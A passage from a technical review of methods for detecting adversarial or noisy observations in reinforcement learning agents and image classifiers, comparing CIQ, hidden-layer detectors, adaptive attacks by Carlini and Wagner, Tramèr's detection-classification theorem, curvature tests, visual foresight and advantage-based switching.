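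CIQ scores higher in every row, and its scores barely change as the interference rate rises. However, the low AC-Rates for DQN are hard to reconcile with the definition. At a 20% interference rate, even an agent that looked at ten observations at a time would have a completely clean input on 11% of steps, and on those steps its action would match by definition. An AC-Rate of 9.7% is possible if the count covers mainly corrupted observations, or if the attack was heavier than labeled.

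Neither measure shows whether the actions are good. An agent that always pushed left would have an AC-Rate of 100% and soon drop the pole. Because CIQ also earns high returns, its high AC-Rate indicates that the agent usually recovers the action it would have chosen from a clean observation.

The CLEVER-Q scores are better read as comparisons between agents than as guarantees. A Cartpole episode ends when the pole leans by about 0.21 radians. If the readings are in the game's usual units, a change of 0.23 could turn a pole leaning left into one leaning right, and a competent agent should then push the other way. The formula also assumes that Q-values change continuously with the input. CIQ's Q-values can jump when a change in the input flips the predicted label, because the agent then switches to its other Q-network. The bound therefore holds for CIQ only while the predicted label stays the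 same.

Yang and colleagues also checked the causal model behind CIQ. They estimated the average effect of interference on the Q-values, then repeated the estimate after adding a random common cause, replacing the interference label with a random one, or removing part of the data. CIQ did best on these checks. These checks measure whether the estimated effect is stable, not whether detecting interference leads to better actions.

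### Interference that changes after training

In Cartpole, changing only the interference rate between training and testing does little harm. CIQ agents trained at 30% earned 195.0 when tested at 10, 20 or 30%, while agents trained at 10% earned 182.8 when tested at 30%. This drop probably occurred because the Q-network for corrupted input had few examples to learn from and the head's probabilities were too low for the new base rate (an output of 30% should be about 62%). Training at a high rate seems safer, at least in this game.

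A new type of interference has a much larger effect. *Causal Inference Q-Network* reports that CIQ earns about 195 in Cartpole on the type it trained with, but only 121 to 168 on the other types. CIQ loses most of its lead against unfamiliar interference, doing about as well as DQN-CF does against familiar noise. The returns don't show whether the head misses the new interference or flags it correctly and passes it to a Q-network that has never dealt with such input. The first problem would require a better detector, and the second a better fallback.

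Yang and colleagues also built CIQ-MI, a version for several types of interference that has one shared encoder and a separate interference decoder for each type. They tested it in Cartpole at a 20% interference rate.

| Trained on | Tested on Gaussian | Tested on adversarial | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 195.1 | 154.2 | 96.3 |
| Adversarial | 153.9 | 195.0 | 105.1 |
| Both | 195.0 | 195.0 | 195.0 |

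Training on both types restores the full return in every condition tested, so the designer can extend CIQ's protection to a known type of interference by including it in training. The table gives no evidence about a third type that neither decoder was trained on.

The returns of 96.3 and 105.1 are lower than the roughly 154 to 195 that should result if the test replaced half of the familiar interference with the unfamiliar kind. The test may instead have applied each type independently at a 20% rate. In that case, 36% of observations would have at least one type of interference, and some would have both.

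CIQ also has trouble when interference is frequent. In Cartpole, it still reaches the target at a 30% rate, but its return declines at 40% and 50%. This fits its reliance on recent clean observations. With a four-step memory, the chance that all four observations are corrupted rises from 0.16% at a 20% rate to 2.6% at 40% and 6.25% at 50%, or about 0.3, 5 and 12 steps of a 200-step episode. At rates this high, it would also be useful to compare CIQ with an agent that always used the Q-network for corrupted input, but none of the five baselines does so.

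All these calculations assume that each observation is corrupted independently of the last. The appendix relaxes this assumption by using interference that follows a Markov chain, in which the chance of corruption at one step depends on whether the previous step was corrupted. The difficulty of this test depends on how long the interference lasts. If a corrupted step has a 90% chance of leading to another, the average run lasts 10 steps, more than twice the length of a four-step memory. An overall corruption rate of 20% doesn't determine the average run length, because it's compatible with many short runs or a few long ones.

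### An attack that takes no account of the head

Yang and colleagues created their adversarial observations with the formula

I(x) = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Q(x, y; θ))

where y is the optimal action. If Q here is the Q-value of that action, the formula makes the best action look even better, which would help the agent. The accompanying text describes an attack on the DQN's loss, so Q probably stands for the loss. The low AC-Rates for DQN under attack also suggest that the perturbations did mislead it in practice.

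With either reading, the formula contains no term for the detection head, so this is not an adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker could instead look for an input x′, within ε of the original, that maximises

J(x′, y) − μ · p(x′)

where J is the loss on the agent's choice of action, p is the head's output and μ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. CIQ offers such an attacker a convenient target, because the head and the Q-networks share an encoder. Success would also do double damage, since a missed attack sends the corrupted observation to the Q-network for clean input.

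The 95.7% detection accuracy and the returns near 195 therefore apply to a fixed, single-step attack of the kind CIQ was trained on. Experiments with adaptive attacks on image detectors give a better idea of what happens when the attacker knows about the detector.

### Replications and later work

No independent replication of CIQ's results appears to have been published as of October 2026. Other work, including the survey *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), cites the method, but a citation doesn't confirm the results. The evidence for CIQ comes from the group that designed it and covers four simulated tasks.

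*Treatment Learning Causal Transformer for Noisy Image Classification* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2022), the closest successor to CIQ, shares three of CIQ's four authors and applies its design to image recognition. Like CIQ, the network predicts a binary label, here whether noise is present, and uses it to select one of two sub-networks, which output the class of the image. The network also uses attention, which lets it weigh different parts of the image against each other.

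The noise in these images includes masked objects, changes of artistic style and adversarial perturbations. It also includes context, so a cat photographed at the waterside may count as noisy even though nothing has interfered with the picture. The noise label therefore covers more than interference. According to the abstract, the method classifies noisy images better than other methods do. This supports the idea of switching between networks, but a classifier's answer doesn't affect the next image it receives. The result therefore can't show whether predicting corruption helps an agent over a whole episode, where one bad action can lead to a state from which it can't recover.

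*ARMOR* (2025) applies a related training principle to drones under physical attack, though it doesn't build on CIQ. During training, a "teacher" encoder receives information about the attack, and a "student" encoder learns to produce a useful latent state without it. The drone's control policy uses the student after deployment. A policy trained against an adversary took nearly 1.2 million time steps to reach a reward of 2,100, and the policies with the teacher and student encoders learned about twice as fast. Like the drop in CIQ's return without true labels, this suggests that information about attacks is valuable during training even if the agent lacks it later. It also suggests that the benefit can reach the policy through a latent state, without a switch between two Q-networks.

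*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method with a similar name but a different purpose. It extends the deep Q-network to learn from recorded data despite bias from a hidden factor that may have influenced both the actions and the rewards. CIQ's demo script creates data of this kind, but CIQ's interference head addresses corruption in the observation the agent has just received.

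## Detector branches on image classifiers and attackers who know about them

Researchers have added detectors similar to CIQ's detection head to image classifiers and, unlike with CIQ, tested them against attackers who adapt to the detector. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) added a small detector network to an image classifier and trained it on attacks they generated. The detector worked well until the attacker took it into account.

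### A detector on the hidden layers

The hidden layers of a classifier turn an image into increasingly abstract features. The detector branches off at one of these layers, passes the features through a few layers of its own and outputs a probability that the image contains an adversarial perturbation.

Metzen and colleagues first trained the classifier in the usual way. They then attacked every training image to make one perturbed copy of each. Finally, they froze the classifier's weights and trained only the detector, using cross-entropy, to tell the originals (label 0) from the copies (label 1).

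Because the weights stay frozen, adding the detector can't make the classifier worse, and a designer can add one to a system already in use. In CIQ, by contrast, the label loss also changes the encoder. The drawback of freezing is that the detector has to use features the classifier learned for another purpose.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and a 32-layer classifier that correctly classified 91.3% of clean test images. The attacks included the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version that takes ten smaller steps, and DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest boundary between two classes. The fast and iterative attacks changed each colour value by at most 1 to 4 levels out of 255, too little for people to see.

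Metzen and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of originals and copies, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored above 80% on every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and above 90% on every attack that reduced it to below 10%. The detector usually worked best at a middle layer, where the features are already abstract but the image still has its full resolution. A later layer worked better for DeepFool.

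Metzen and colleagues' intended fallback was to switch off autonomous operation and call a human. If attacks are much rarer in real use than in this even split, that person would mostly be answering false alarms.

### Attacks that the detector has not seen

A detector trained on small perturbations also caught larger ones from the same attack, but one trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the same weakness in a similar detector by another group. A designer should therefore train on the smallest perturbations that still fool the classifier.

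Transfer between attacks was also lopsided. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the iterative attack recognised the weaker single-step attack, but the reverse did not hold. In a second experiment, on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on the single-step attack was 89% accurate on that attack but only 61% accurate on one version of DeepFool. A detector trained on the other version of DeepFool was 81% to 91% accurate on all five attacks. This suggests that it is better to train on strong attacks, although detectors trained on DeepFool had transferred badly on CIFAR-10.

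In the ImageNet experiment, a detector trained on a weak setting of the iterative attack did no better than chance, but one trained on a stronger setting recognised the weak one with 78% accuracy. So the weak setting's perturbations did leave a detectable pattern, which the first detector had failed to learn during training.

Later designs used more of the classifier. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) put a detector on every hidden layer and combined their outputs. Across four well-known attacks, its accuracy averaged 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another, but those averages don't measure accuracy on other attacks. *Learning to Verify* (2026) still lists recognising unseen attacks as a requirement for detectors, and argues for comparing the behaviour of several models instead of trusting one confidence score.

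### Attackers who target the detector

Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker with access to the detector's gradients. This attacker tries to raise both the classifier's loss and the detector's loss, weighted by a parameter σ that ranges from 0, where the attacker ignores the detector, to 1, where it ignores the classifier. They excluded images that the classifier still got right from the scoring, since an attacker can always evade a detector by leaving the image unchanged.

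With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell almost to 50%, while the classifier correctly classified less than 30% of the attacked images. The perturbations changed each colour value by at most 1 level out of 255.

To harden the detector, Metzen and colleagues generated new attacks against its current version for every training batch, with σ chosen at random. The hardened detector stayed above 70% for every σ. However, the test used the same kind of attack as the training, so an attacker with a better search method might do more damage.

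In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used a better search method against ten detectors of four kinds, taken from seven papers.

- Three, including the one by Metzen and colleagues, trained a neural network to recognise perturbed images.
- Three used principal component analysis, which re-expresses data along the directions in which it varies most, to look for unusual patterns or to discard them.
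- Two used statistical tests to compare images with a sample of natural ones.
- Two changed the conditions slightly, by blurring the image or randomly switching off parts of the network, in the hope that a wrong answer would be less stable than a right one.

Carlini and Wagner considered attackers who didn't know there was a detector, attackers who knew its type and how its designers had trained it, and attackers who also had its weights. Each attack had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer. The best-informed attackers nearly always succeeded, so the success rate was little help in comparing detectors. Carlini and Wagner instead measured how much the attacker had to change the image, using the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A useful detector would force the attacker to make changes that people could see.

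Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and found that six were significantly weaker than their designers had believed, even against attackers who didn't know about them. The detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version of it that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images.

Attackers with full knowledge of the detectors defeated all ten. Five detectors made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made a real difference only on simple images. The table gives average distances for four of the detectors. MNIST is a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits.

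| Detector | Images | Distance without detector | Distance with detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Branch on hidden layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Density of hidden features | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Randomly switched-off units | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |

The 34% increase is small in absolute terms because the starting distance was tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.227 spread evenly over all of them changes each by 0.004, or about one level out of 255. On MNIST, the distances for the last two detectors are large enough that people begin to notice the changes.

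Results on digits often failed to carry over to photographs. The density detector looks for images whose hidden features are unlike those of natural images in the same class, but on CIFAR-10 it scored the perturbed image as more natural than the original 80% of the time. One of the detectors based on principal components relied mostly on the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are nearly always zero and which attacks tended to change. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such blank border, and the detector found no difference between the original and perturbed images.

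The detector that randomly switches off units was the hardest to evade. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, though they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the perturbed images. They traced the failure to how they had set up the attack, tried again and succeeded 98% of the time. A detector may therefore survive an adaptive attack only because the attack was poorly designed.

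Keeping the detector's weights secret did little to stop attacks. Attackers who trained their own copy of Metzen's detector on different data could fool the original 84% of the time on MNIST, and 98% of the time if they made the perturbation 28% larger.

These results don't fully establish how secure the hardened detector is, because Carlini and Wagner trained their copy in the ordinary way, on a fixed set of attacks. They do show that 99% accuracy on simple attacks is poor evidence of security, and CIQ's 95.7% in Cartpole is the same kind of evidence. Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers report the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate and test against an attacker who knows the detector. Detectors for robot sensors and text have since faced such attackers too.

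### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting worst-case perturbations is only slightly easier than classifying the perturbed inputs correctly, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

A classifier that can reject inputs is robust on a clean image x, up to distance ε, if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of x. Tramèr proved that such a classifier can be turned into one that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2.

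Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The new classifier runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's answer, which must be right because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one the detector accepts, and uses the answer for that image.

The search can always find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. If the search finds another accepted image first, that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's answer for it is also right. In the theory of error-correcting codes, the same argument shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

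A detector robust to changes of 8 levels out of 255 would therefore give a classifier robust to changes of 4 levels, with an error rate no higher than the detector's. Conversely, a classifier robust up to ε/2 gives a detector robust up to ε, although this detector rejects some clean images.

The construction is too computationally inefficient to use in practice. It searches a space with thousands of dimensions, and when the detector is a neural network, no practical method is guaranteed to find an image the detector accepts. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility that efficient robust detectors exist but efficient robust classifiers don't.

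Tramèr used the relation mainly to check published claims. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9. If that is right, the construction gives a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. He examined 14 detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed, though none of the papers behind them claimed such a breakthrough. More likely, the detectors had not been tested against a strong enough attack. One paper claimed robustness on MNIST to changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

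Tramèr doubts that even an impractically slow classifier could be as robust as these detectors' claims imply, though he concedes that he can't rule it out. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but generalizes poorly to new ones, which suggests a shortage of data rather than computing power. His construction adds computing time but needs no more data than the detector did.

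Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, fit the relation closely. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4 levels, and the best certified detector was provably robust on 37% for changes of up to 8. When both limits were doubled, the figures fell to 33% and 32%. The option to reject therefore lets a system cope with perturbations about twice as large, but both approaches leave most images without a guarantee.

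*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes provable defences as often needing too much computation to be practical, and it places detection among the defences that offer no guarantee. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) aims to combine detection with a guarantee for classifiers that are already trained. A Lipschitz margin is based on the same idea as the CLEVER-Q score. Tramèr's relation suggests that a fair test of any such detector would compare it with the best certified classifier at half the perturbation size.

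The theorem covers only worst-case changes within a fixed distance. A detector can still be excellent at spotting black-outs or dead sensors, as CIQ's head is in Cartpole. The theorem also doesn't apply to adversarial patches, such as a sticker on a road sign, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't have the properties of a distance.

### A curvature test for game-playing agents

Agents face the same attacks as classifiers. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) presents a detector for these attacks that needs no attack labels. It relies on a trace that the attacker's search tends to leave.

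An attacker fools an agent by searching near one observation for a point where the network strongly prefers a wrong action. The search lowers the loss for that action and stops near a local minimum. The loss can't curve steeply downwards there, or the attacker could have lowered it more by going a little further. Clean observations don't come from such a search, and training adjusts the network's weights to suit all observations at once. There is therefore no reason to expect a clean observation to be near a local minimum, and the loss around it usually does curve downwards.

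The detector measures this curvature. Let J(s) be −log of the probability that the policy gives to its preferred action on observation s. The detector takes a small step η, based on the sign of the gradient of J, and compares the loss it finds there with the loss that a straight line would predict:

L(s) = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s) · η] ≈ ½ ηᵀHη

H is the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the loss curves. Suppose J(s) is 0.20 and extrapolating along the slope gives 0.30 after the step. If the actual value is 0.26, then L is −0.04 and the loss curves downwards, as it tends to around clean observations. If the actual value is close to 0.30, then L is near zero and the loss has little or no downward curve.

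Before deployment, the designer records the mean and standard deviation of L over a clean run. Once deployed, the detector flags any observation whose L is more than t standard deviations from that mean, and the designer sets t to give the desired false alarm rate. Each check takes one gradient computation and two evaluations of the policy.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen proved a limit on the downward curvature at a perturbed observation, assuming the attacker's search has reached a local minimum. Real attacks often stop before reaching one. The test still caught at least 99.4% of perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step, in each of seven Atari games at a false alarm rate of 1%. Carlini and Wagner's attack was harder to detect.

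Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then tested their detector against attackers who knew about it. The first attack had already broken an older statistical detector, and it again cut that detector's detection rate to below 2%, while their own detector still caught 86% or more in the six games tested. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that was also designed to keep L low evaded their detector more often. The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 1%.

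| Game | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| RiverRaid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |

The average falls from 86% to 63%, which is much better than any of the ten image detectors achieved against a fully informed attacker. But Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only settings in which the attack lost at most 10% of its impact. Perturbations that were harder to detect also changed the agent's action less often, so an attacker willing to lose more impact could presumably evade the detector more often. This trade-off benefits the defender, but the table doesn't show its full extent. The dropout detector only narrowly avoided defeat, which is another reason for caution, since a later attack may do better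 than the one in the table.

How useful these rates are depends on how many observations the attacker has to alter. In Seaquest, the informed attacker gets a single altered frame past the detector 62% of the time. If misses were independent, ten altered frames would all get past it less than 1% of the time. Ten clean frames would set off at least one false alarm about 10% of the time. This kind of detector is therefore better at catching a sustained attack than one well-timed change, and because of the false alarms, the agent would need a fallback that does little harm when used often. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen didn't test a fallback, so their results don't show whether the agent would have scored more points with one.

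### Newer attacks on Atari agents

Attackers of agents can also plan over time. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to generate each perturbation based on earlier ones and on its likely effect on future reward. With access to the agent's weights, the attack cut a Q-network's average score in Pong from 19.8 to −21.0, the lowest possible score. Without that access, it cut the score to −18.3.

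He and colleagues then ran two detectors on 1,000 attacked states from each of several attack methods in Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. EPS-AD compares the statistics of an observation with those of natural ones. Layer Regression relies on perturbations disturbing some layers of a network more than others. In Pong, EPS-AD caught 83% of fast gradient sign perturbations and Layer Regression caught 77%, but they caught only 45% and 35% of the new attack's perturbations. Another attack, which uses a generative network, was about as hard to catch. Detection rates were slightly higher in the other two games.

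Those rates count only attacked states. A detector that flagged 45% of all observations at random would also catch 45% of attacks, so the rates show which attacks are easier to catch but not whether either detector is useful. The attack was also not adaptive, since its training rewarded small perturbations and wrong actions but not evading EPS-AD or Layer Regression. It still got past each detector more than half the time in Pong.

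He and colleagues did measure how defences affected the score, though these defences apply to every observation and don't detect attacks. Under the new attack, a Q-network with adversarial training averaged −10.2 in Pong. One whose input went through a median filter, which smooths out isolated pixels, averaged 3.0, and one that used a generative model to reconstruct each frame averaged 5.4. With no attack, the filter lowered the score from 19.8 to 18.2 and the reconstruction lowered it to 19.5. Cleaning every frame amounts to using the fallback all the time, so in Pong a perfect detector that limited cleaning to attacked frames would raise the score in a clean game by at most 1.6 points. Carlini and Wagner found that blurring images of digits undid 80% of the attacks by someone who didn't expect it, but an attacker who planned for the blur succeeded with perturbations no larger than before.

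## Two detectors trained without attack labels: predicted frames and unexpected rewards

Each observation an agent receives follows from the previous one and from the agent's latest action, whereas the pictures an image classifier receives are unrelated. An agent can learn from clean play how observations normally follow one another, then check new observations against that knowledge without any examples of attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) did this by predicting the next frame of a game. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) instead looked for outcomes that differed from what the agent expected.

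### Visual foresight

Lin and colleagues gave the agent a second network, which takes the last few frames and actions and predicts the frame that is about to arrive. The policy then runs on both the predicted frame x̂ and the received frame x. The agent raises an alarm if the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold H:

Σₐ |π(a | x̂) − π(a | x)| > H

Here π(a | x) is the policy's probability of taking action a on frame x. The sum is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 2 when no action has a nonzero probability in both. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame.

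The detector compares action probabilities because an adversarial perturbation changes the pixels very little. The change may well be smaller than the predictor's own errors, so comparing pixels could miss it. The attacker chose the perturbation to change the agent's action, so it shows up clearly in the action probabilities. Corruption that doesn't change those probabilities raises no alarm, but it doesn't affect the agent's choice either.

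To train the predictor, Lin and colleagues recorded a million frames per game from trained Q-networks made to act at random 30% of the time. The random moves presumably showed the predictor situations that a skilled player avoids. They used five Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man) and three attacks (the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, and Carlini and Wagner's attack). Each attack could change a pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one brightness level out of 255.

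They measured detection by precision, the share of flagged frames that are corrupted, and recall, the share of corrupted frames that the detector flags. In all five games, visual foresight compared favourably with three detectors that examine one frame at a time. One smooths the frame, another compresses and rebuilds it, and the third randomly switches off parts of the network, like the detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to evade.

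The attacker perturbed half of the frames in this test, so precision was higher than it would be if attacks were rare. But Lin and colleagues made the test stricter by counting only perturbations that changed the agent's action.

In Pong, the detector also worked better when the predicted frames were more accurate. Lin and colleagues tested this with versions of the predictor saved at six points in its training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations. An inaccurate prediction can lead the policy to choose a different action even when the observed frame is clean, which raises a false alarm. The method therefore suits games and controlled robot workspaces better than a busy street, where the next image is harder to predict accurately.

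### Acting on the predicted frame

Lin and colleagues also varied the share of frames the attacker perturbed, from none to all, and measured the agent's score. The agent kept much of its score even when the attacker perturbed a large share of the frames, but not when it used the same detector and took a random action after each alarm. The agent therefore needed the predicted frame as well as the detector to preserve its score.

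*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives exact scores for the team's own implementation of visual foresight in Pong and Freeway. They also tested it against universal perturbations. An attacker computes a universal perturbation once and adds it to every later frame, which takes far less time during play than computing a new one for each frame. The table shows average scores over ten games, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

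| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, no defence | Freeway, visual foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| Fast gradient sign method | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| Universal, a separate pattern for each frame of the input | −21.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| Universal, the same pattern on every frame | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| Average gradient from the start of the current game | −20.0 | −19.7 | 2.0 | 24.1 |
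| Average gradient from an earlier game | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

Visual foresight fully restores the Pong score under the fast gradient sign method but has no effect on the last two attacks in that game. In Freeway it restores at least 60% of the normal score in every row. Its false alarms appear to do little harm, since it doesn't lower the score in a clean game of Pong and lowers it by about 6% in a clean game of Freeway.

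The failures probably occur because the policy takes four frames as input, and this implementation replaces only the newest one with a prediction. Under a universal perturbation, the three older frames carry the attacker's pattern too. The policy then gets corrupted input in both runs, so its action probabilities may hardly differ. Lin and colleagues argued that an attacker can't alter frames already in the agent's memory, but this protects only frames that were clean when they arrived.

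The fast gradient sign method computes a new perturbation for all four frames at each step. Tekgul and colleagues point out that a real attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory to do this. Visual foresight therefore does best against the least practical attack in the table, and it fails against some attacks that were not designed to evade it.

Larger perturbations can do less harm to a defended agent. When Tekgul and colleagues doubled the limit to 0.02, the agent's Pong score under the first universal attack rose from 0.7 to 9.4, perhaps because larger changes set off more alarms. But in Freeway, the score under the attack from the start of the current game fell from 24.1 to 1.1.

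They also tested an agent that had no detector but was trained to keep its actions stable under small perturbations. With perturbations limited to 0.01, this agent scored a perfect 21.0 in Pong against all five attacks, so tolerating the attack worked better than detecting it here. At 0.02, about five times the limit used in its training, it lost heavily under all five attacks, while visual foresight still scored 21.0 against the fast gradient sign method.

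Tekgul and colleagues' own detector compares the agent's pattern of actions with a reference pattern. It learns from 12 clean games how often each action follows another, and uses 24 more to set its threshold. In Pong it detected all five attacks without a false alarm. When it detects an attack, it stops the game. They counted this as avoiding a loss, so the agent never lost. The detector needs at least 400 steps, or about 27 seconds of play, before it can raise an alarm.

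### When the attack persists

During a long attack, the predictor has to work from either corrupted frames or its own earlier predictions. Lin and colleagues used the corrupted frames, because a perturbation computed to fool the policy should have little effect on the predictor, which is a different network. In their tests, the gap in action probabilities still revealed an attack lasting 200 consecutive frames.

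This works only while the corrupted frames still show what is happening in the game. During a black-out they show nothing, so the predictor has to use its own predictions as input, and its errors build up. If it misjudges the speed of the ball in Pong by half a pixel per step, the predicted ball is 5 pixels off after ten steps. It also has no information about the opponent's moves during the black-out.

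The alarm could also continue long after an attack ends if the agent has been making new predictions from its earlier ones. By then the predicted frame may be so wrong that the policy outputs a different action for it than for the true frame. The detector would then flag the true frame, the agent would discard it, and the next prediction would be based on the wrong predicted frame instead.

In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) built an agent that can switch from observations to its own predictions and back. It uses DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system with a world model, a network that learns how the environment responds to actions. The world model compresses each observation into a latent state, and it can also predict the next latent state without an observation. The agent acts on this predicted state when it rejects an observation.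 Once it accepts an observation again, it resets its internal record of the episode to match that observation.

The agent rejects an observation if the world model's error in reconstructing it is more than five standard deviations from the average in normal driving. The model reconstructs each observation on its own, without that record, so a drifting prediction can't make the agent reject a true observation.

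In a four-lane driving task in the CARLA simulator, this agent scored higher than three alternatives under all five kinds of visual corruption. Corrupting a larger share of the observations generally did more harm than corrupting each one more severely. If each observation is corrupted independently, raising the rate from 75% to 87.5% doubles the average run of corrupted observations from four to eight, so the agent has to drive for longer without a clean observation.

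The argument that an attack on the policy does not affect the predictor is also weaker for agents of this type. Lin and colleagues used two separate networks, but in DreamerV3 the policy takes the world model's latent state as input, so the attacker's perturbation passes through an encoder that both the policy and the predictor depend on. According to *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on four such agents, a perturbed image can distort the agent's memory of the episode, its value estimates and its imagined futures. These distortions can compound as the agent continues to act, according to *WMAttack* (2026), which automates the search for strong attacks.

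### The advantage as an alarm

Havens and colleagues looked for attacks in how well the agent's actions turn out. Their measure is the advantage, which Behzadan and Munir define as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of state s, meaning the future reward the agent expects if it follows its policy from there. The advantage is how much better or worse action a is than the policy's average. The agent can estimate it after each step from the reward r and the value of the next state s′:

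A ≈ r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If V is accurate and nothing has changed, these estimates average zero over time. If they stay negative, the agent keeps doing worse than it expected. Havens and colleagues assume that the reward channel is secure, so an attacker who changes only the observations can lower the agent's reward but can't hide the drop.

The Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy (MLAH) has two sub-policies, one intended for normal conditions and one for attacks, each with its own value estimates. A master policy decides which of the two acts. It receives only two numbers, the recent advantage according to each sub-policy's value estimates, and not the observation itself. The master should keep using the normal sub-policy while the results fit that sub-policy's value estimates, and switch if they start to fit the other's better.

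Training uses no interference labels. Each sub-policy learns from the steps on which it was in charge, and the master learns from the reward that follows its choices. At first both sub-policies' value estimates are mostly noise, so the master can't choose well. As the sub-policies specialise, their estimates improve, which helps the master choose between them and lets them specialise further. Havens and colleagues acknowledge that this process can be unstable. The designer can give the process a better start by first training the normal sub-policy on clean data.

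### Returns with two sub-policies

Havens and colleagues used three simulated control tasks: balancing a pendulum on a cart, driving a car out of a valley, and making a one-legged robot hop. The attacker added random noise to the readings, either centred on zero or biased in one direction, rather than adversarial perturbations. In most examples, 5,000 steps of attack alternated with 10,000 clean steps.

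The comparison of returns uses an "oracle" master that is told when the attack is on, so it doesn't test detection. The baseline is proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that trains a single policy. The table gives returns under attacks that switch on and off at random, on a scale where 1 is the best clean result.

| Average length of an attack | Return during training: one policy | Return during training: oracle | Clean test: one policy | Clean test: oracle |
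|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 steps | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 2 steps | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The last two rows differ only in the length of the attacks, since the attacker corrupts half of the steps in both. With long attacks, the single policy earns less than half of the best return even in a clean test, because training on corrupted readings has worsened its normal behaviour. The oracle version keeps clean and corrupted experience separate and earns close to the best return. In the hopping task, the single policy did better during attacks, but the oracle version did much better on clean readings. Separate sub-policies may therefore do more to preserve normal skills than to help under attack.

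The paper's theory explains why the length matters. Let m be the chance that a clean step follows a clean step, and n the chance that a clean step follows an attacked one. With V₀ as the value of clean conditions and V₁ as the lower value under attack, a single policy underestimates the clean value by

(V₀ − V₁)(1 − m) / (1 − m + n)

and a separate normal sub-policy underestimates it by only

(V₀ − V₁)(1 − m)

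Suppose V₀ is 100 and V₁ is 20. With attacks of 200 steps (m = 0.995 and n = 0.005), the first error is 40 and the second is 0.4. With attacks of two steps (m = n = 0.5), both are 40. Havens and colleagues' condition for an advantage, n < m, requires attacks to come in runs. They describe it as meaning that clean steps are more common than attacked ones, but the two are equally common in the 200-step example, which meets the condition.

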